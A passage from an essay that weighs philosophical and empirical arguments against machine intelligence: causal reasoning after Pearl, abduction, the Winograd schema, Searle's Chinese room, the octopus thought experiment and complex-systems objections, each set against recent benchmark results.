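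Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose a randomised trial finds that half the patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have lived. If a patient took the treatment and died, it was harmless in the first case and fatal in the second. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart with any trial, because they cannot both treat and not treat the same patient.

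Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem shows that this is normal. It covers systems with finitely many variables in which causes never run in a circle. If someone picks such a system at random, from any smooth distribution over the possibilities, the facts at one level have zero probability of settling every question at the next. Answering a question about doing therefore requires some knowledge about doing or imagining. There are rare exceptions at the step from doing to imagining. In the room where X causes Y, for example, someone who knew the results of every experiment could also work out what would have happened in any other case.

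### From the theorem to machines

In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl described the achievements of deep learning as curve fitting, which is limited to finding associations. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the argument to current systems, holding that virtually all language models learn only from observational data and are therefore "provably restricted to Level 1", the level of association. Any causal reasoning they seem to do must then come from regularities in their training data.

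The theorem is sound, but it doesn't prove enough to support this use of it. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, since much of their field consists of drawing causal conclusions from observations and a few assumptions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information those assumptions must supply. For some families of systems with n yes-or-no variables, the missing information grows in proportion to n², so ten times as many variables require about a hundred times as much. But a learner that knows which variables directly affect which others needs only observational data to work out the effects of interventions, provided that every combination of values sometimes occurs and no hidden cause acts on several variables.

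The claim that language models have only observational data is also doubtful, because the text they learn from can report experiments. "We gave the drug to 1,000 patients chosen by lot, and 250 survived" describes an intervention, even though the model only observes the words. A model that learns from this sentence has learned the result of an intervention second-hand, which is the kind of knowledge the theorem requires.

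Pearl accepted this in an interview with Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*. GPT-4 had impressed him, and he said he had to "reconsider my proof" because he hadn't allowed for causal information in the text itself. He tested it with a story from his own book, in which a captain signals and two riflemen shoot a prisoner. Pearl asked what would have happened if the first rifleman had not fired, which is a question about imagining. After some prompting, ChatGPT explained that the prisoner would still have died, because the second rifleman's shot was enough to kill him. Pearl gave the answer an A+. A comment on *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* makes the fair point that this leaves his framework intact and changes only how it applies to machine learning.

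Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own. He thought a user would have to prompt it again from scratch for a problem about inoculations that had the same structure as the firing squad problem. In 2026 he still argued that scaling will not turn language models into general intelligence. According to a summary reproduced in *Scaling won't get you to AGI* (2026), he objects that these models receive only doctors' interpretations, never hospitals' raw data. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports a similar view in the research literature. Reasoning models have narrowed the gap on familiar questions about interventions, but they do much worse when the variables have unfamiliar names, and they remain weak on counterfactuals.

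The theorem can't settle these claims, which are about how well models generalise and need to be tested. They also don't clearly separate machines from people, because most people know that smoking causes cancer from being told so. Pearl himself compares a language model to a pupil whose teachers learned from books.

### Agents that run experiments

Reinforcement learning also lets a machine act and learn from the results of its own interventions. Pearl places such a system at "level one and three-fourths" rather than level two because he thinks it can't infer anything about an action it hasn't tried or about two actions in combination. That seems too strict, since AlphaZero, for example, chose strong moves in positions it had never encountered.

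In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether a system could learn to experiment just by reading about experiments. They generated records of an expert investigating systems of five variables, A to E. The expert set each variable in turn, watched the effects, and then chose the best action for raising a particular variable. A network learned to imitate these records without acting itself. In every training system, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in new systems where D had the strongest influence on E.

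The network experimented, discovered the link and used it, and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's method much more closely than any strategy based on correlations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the network still had to intervene in each new system to learn its causes. It had learned from passive data how to find them. Lampinen and colleagues found that a language model trained only on next-word prediction could also extend such a method to new cases if its prompt contained a few examples with explanations.

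Current models are much less impressive when they have to design a whole investigation. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them on simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had fallen. A model had 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair, with about 25 controls to choose from. The researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so a model that relied on what it had read about greenhouses would often go wrong. A repair counted as successful if it achieved at least 90% of the improvement from the best known repair.

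| Method | Systems repaired |
|---|---|
| Random controls and settings | 13% |
| Rank controls by correlation with output, then test them | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra, average of three runs | 53% |

Astra got four times as many right as random choice, but hardly more than a short script. It repaired only 6% of the systems whose output had two independent causes. It usually tested the right controls in the right direction, but ran a working repair in only about half of its attempts, often because it had missed a second control or the right setting. Memory was part of the problem, since Astra received only its latest result and its own notes at each turn. When the researchers supplied the full history, the share of systems that Astra both repaired and correctly explained rose from 41% to 56%.

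Of the 17 models that Chen and colleagues tested on questions that specified what to compare, nine were right at least 96% of the time. So models can obtain and use evidence about interventions, but they are unreliable at deciding which evidence to collect. The study compares the models with scripts, not people, so it doesn't show how well an engineer would do.

The causal hierarchy theorem therefore limits systems trained only by observation, without reports of experiments or helpful assumptions. People restricted in the same way would face the same limit. They overcome it by acting, by listening to others and, in Pearl's view, by starting life with an innate causal template. Pearl sees nothing to stop machines from doing the same. He told Mackenzie that a machine able to choose its own experiments and modify its theory will eventually become smarter than scientists. His argument is about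 how to reach superintelligence, and doesn't support the claim that it is unreachable.

### Forming an explanation

In the 19th century the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce named a kind of reasoning that starts from a puzzle and guesses what lies behind it. He called it abduction. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives his schema, which in slightly different words is:

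1. Someone notices a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be only to be expected.
3. So there is some reason to suspect A.

A man who finds his kitchen floor wet might suspect the washing machine, since a leak would make the puddle unsurprising. His suspicion isn't a deduction, because the dog may have knocked over its water bowl, nor is it simply a generalisation from past cases, because the machine may never have leaked before.

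In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Larson based a case against machine intelligence on abduction, in which people guess "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities" (quoted in The Next Web, 2021). AI had tried deduction, in programs that apply rules, and induction, in systems that generalise from data. Larson holds that abduction is neither, that it is central to common sense, and that nobody has any idea how to program it. Abductive logic programming was an earlier attempt, but Larson told TechTalks' *Abductive inference* that it was a variant of deduction.

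A review published by the Independent Institute reduces the argument of Larson's book to two premises, that human-level intelligence requires abduction and that no one knows how to program it. These premises imply at most that computers don't yet think as people do. The reviewer points out that Larson never shows that programming abduction is impossible.

A machine may be able to perform abduction even if no one can write down an algorithm for it, because training can produce abilities that nobody knows how to program, such as recognising faces in photographs. In a strict sense, algorithms for forming explanations do exist. For example, a program could try every short program in turn and keep those that reproduce the data. That would be far too slow for most purposes, so the question is how anything finds good explanations quickly.

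Peirce's schema describes why a guess deserves attention but not where the guess came from, even when a person makes it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that A already appears in the second line, so someone must have thought of A before the inference begins. If this omission makes abduction mysterious in machines, it makes abduction equally mysterious in people.

### Testing machines on explanations

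The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, an admirer of Larson, changed his mind after testing ChatGPT. Mind Matters' *No AI Overlords?* (2021) presented his account of Larson's book, according to which computers by their nature can't do some kinds of thinking. In Mind Matters' *Inferring the Best Explanation Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Dembski described giving ChatGPT a story with no explanation attached. In the story, a pianist playing in his home town's bar suddenly has to stop. His best friend puts a gun to his head, the pianist thanks him and resumes, and the crowd thinks nothing of it.

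ChatGPT suggested that the pianist had a medical condition that made him freeze, and that only a fright could end it. When Dembski added the word "hiccups", it immediately answered that the friend was frightening the hiccups away. Google's Bard failed even with the hint. Dembski, who had considered Larson's case conclusive, concluded that he could hardly deny that ChatGPT was capable of this kind of inference.

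This is only one story, and Frankfurt's objection applies to the second answer because the word "hiccups" already contained most of the hypothesis. The first answer is better evidence, since ChatGPT came close without any candidates to choose from. A colleague of Dembski's suggested that the model succeeds because it has far more hypotheses available than any person, much as a chess program examines far more positions. That may explain how a machine might be good at abduction, but it isn't a reason to deny that the machine is good at it.

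Larger tests separate choosing an explanation from inventing one. In a standard test, ART, the solver reads the beginning and end of a short story and picks the likelier of two accounts of what happened in between. *Abductive Computational Systems* (2025) reports that the best model in the original 2020 study was right 68.9% of the time, and people 91.4%. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November 2026) reports 88% to 94% for the four larger models it tested. The test has been public for years, so some of the improvement may come from models having seen it.

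Inventing explanations is harder. When models had to diagnose medical cases without a list of options, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 62% of the time when it answered directly and 66% when it wrote out its reasoning, while the average over all eight models was 38%. The most telling weakness was that models rarely changed their first answer as new evidence arrived. In this test, they read a few facts about a cyberattack, named the likely culprit, then read a few more, over four to six rounds. People also cling to first impressions. Salimi and colleagues had switched off the models' built-in reasoning for this test or reduced it to a minimum, and none of the eight was among the strongest models of the time.

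*Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey from April 2026, describes abduction in language models as still at an early stage. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) describes the ability to infer hidden causes of behaviour as poorly understood. But the games of ARC-AGI-3 largely test abduction, since players must guess the rules from what happens on the screen, and Astra usually guessed them in fewer moves than people did. At least in such small worlds, a machine can form explanations and give them up when they fail.

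Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that a language model only appears to perform abduction, because it generates text from learned associations and the texts it learned from encode people's reasoning. None of these scores would change their view, because it concerns the inner process. If they are right, this may matter for trust, since they argue that people must check the outputs critically. But their claim doesn't predict that a machine will find fewer correct explanations than a person, and P4 depends on that prediction.

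The essay *AI and the Structure of Reasoning* makes a related argument. Deduction can't justify itself, and neither can induction, as Hume showed, yet people rely on both. The essay infers that people must have some more general way of thinking, which it calls Invention, and says that generative AI lacks it. The inference to Invention is weak, because people can rely on induction out of habit, as Hume thought they do, and a machine can have the same habit.

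Larson's argument about what machines can do has failed in its strong form, because they now produce explanations that nobody gave them. The evidence leaves a narrower doubt about how well machines abandon a bad explanation outside simple games.

### A test of common sense

Siegel's favourite example of a missing ability was common sense, and in 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed a way to test for it. The Winograd Schema Challenge uses pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. It was modelled on an example Terry Winograd gave in the early 1970s: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a solver apparently needs to know something about councils and protests.

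The test was attractive because anyone could mark it, most people found it easy, and a machine that guessed would get only half the answers right. For years, machines did little better than that. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance came in 2018 and scored 57.1% on the original set of 285 examples. In 2019, within a year of Siegel's essay, a language model called RoBERTa reached 90.1%, close to the human score, after further training on similar problems.

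In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), including the language-model sceptic Gary Marcus, reviewed how programs came to score well on the challenge. By then, few people took the scores as proof of common sense. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* compares the challenge to Turing's test, which a program can also pass by exploiting its weaknesses.

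One weakness of the test is that word associations alone can give the right answer. In "The racing car passed the school bus because it was going so fast", someone who knew only that "fast" often appears near "racing car" would correctly choose the car as the meaning of "it". If the sentence ended in "so slow", the same method would point to the bus. A good schema has to avoid such associations, and it is hard to be sure that hundreds of schemas all do. Asking for an explanation as well as an answer would help, but would also make the test much harder to write and mark.

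The test did measure something, since systems with access to plenty of word associations failed it before 2018. The models that passed had learned many more regularities from text, and some of these were probably facts about how the world works. Writers seldom state the obvious, which is one reason people had expected models to fail. But writers do write as if the obvious were true, so training a network to predict the next word rewards it for learning obvious facts, such as that a trophy won't fit in a suitcase if the trophy is too big.

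The claim that data can't supply common sense was also about ability, and text turned out to supply much more common sense than the sceptics expected, though not all of it reliably. Leading models of early 2026 could still treat a riddle about eggs as a trick question when it wasn't one, at least when they had to answer immediately. Studdiford and Lupyan found that people also fall short when asked about everyday events.

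### The room and the octopus

The best-known argument about meaning assumes that the machine performs as well as anyone could want. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, follows the rules and hands back other shapes, which are excellent answers. The people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands neither the questions nor his answers.

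Searle concluded that following a program can't be enough for understanding, because the man follows the program and understands nothing. A computer has only the symbols and the rules, just as he does. The usual reply is that the man is one part of a larger system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and would still not know what the words mean.

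Intuition may be a poor guide here because the story hides how much work is involved. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and performs roughly two operations per weight for each token. A man doing one operation a second by hand would need about 11,000 years to produce a single token. It is hard to have reliable intuitions about what that process would understand if it ran a trillion times faster.

P4 can be assessed without settling this debate, because Searle's argument limits what programs can understand but not what they can do. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and it would have to answer questions about physics or law if asked. A room that answered every question better than the best experts would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, even though the man inside understood no more than before. Searle thought that people can understand because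 brains have causal powers that programs lack, but he didn't identify those powers.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument about ability. In their thought experiment, two people, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns which replies usually follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

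In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus learns the patterns in messages between two people, A and B, and then replies to A in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply with the kind of praise B used to give. But when A writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fend it off with some sticks, the octopus has no useful reply because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns only from the form of language can't learn its meaning, which they define as the link between words and what speakers intend to convey.

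Lampinen and colleagues class this as an argument about causal structure, since the octopus doesn't know how the world the messages describe works, so a similar reply applies. The octopus has only overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model is trained on survival guides, biology textbooks and many accounts of meeting bears. Bender and Koller got useless continuations when they tried the bear message on GPT-2, but chatbots now answer it sensibly.

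A defender can say that the new models have only been trained on more text, and that they would fail when faced with a danger nobody has written about. That is a reasonable prediction, but it makes the dispute about performance on new tasks, which evidence can settle. Form can also reveal a good deal about the situation that produced it. The Othello network, for example, was trained only on lists of moves but learned to track the state of the board.

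Bender and Koller's other example is a system that reads Java programs but never sees what they do when they run. They argue that it couldn't learn to run them. That would be right if the programs contained no clues, but real collections of code contain comments and tests that state what a function should return. Coding agents can also run a program and read the result, so they have more than form to work with. Many leading models learn from pictures as well as words. The octopus example thus illustrates a limit on training from form alone, which current systems have moved away from.

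People have an advantage over the octopus because they see and touch many of the things they talk about, but they still depend on words for much of what they know. No one alive today has met Napoleon or touched a quark. People connect these words to experience through long chains of other words, pictures and measurements, and nobody has shown how much direct experience such a chain must start with.

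### Minds too complex to model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most sweeping claim, that a machine with human-level intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They argue that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. A machine that equalled it would need a mathematical model of that system, and they hold that nobody can model such systems in a way that would run on a computer.

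They use "complex system" to mean one that exchanges energy with its surroundings, whose parts change how they interact, and whose behaviour depends on context and history. Data from such a system's past may therefore fail to represent its future. Brains, conversations and economies are complex in this sense, but a clock is not, however many gears it has.

Nobody can predict in detail what a particular brain will do, but that doesn't mean nobody can build something with a mind's abilities. Even a very simple system can be hard to predict and easy to recreate. One such system starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). A small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, so an error of one part in ten billion makes the forecast useless after about 33 steps. Yet anyone can program the same rule and get a system that behaves in just as rich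 a way, though it won't follow the original step for step.

A machine can outperform a mind without modelling it. AlphaZero mastered chess without a model of any chess player's brain. Superintelligence is defined by results, and evolution produced human minds without modelling them either. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that a trained network is a mathematical model fitted to data from complex systems, and that it will fail when those systems change. This is their best argument, but it now rests on a forecast that trained systems can't adapt, not on the impossibility of modelling brains. The tests on unseen tasks measure whether systems can adapt.

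One clear result so far counts against the forecast. Landgrebe and Smith consider human conversation a complex system of this kind and argued that machines wouldn't master it. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at once. When the machine was GPT-4.5 playing a character, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. Holding a job or a friendship for years would be a much harder test than a five-minute conversation.

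People face the same complexity and have no mathematical model of it. They cope with a changing economy by noticing mistakes and adjusting, and they often get it wrong. If that is enough for human intelligence, the lack of a complete model can't by itself rule out intelligence in a machine.
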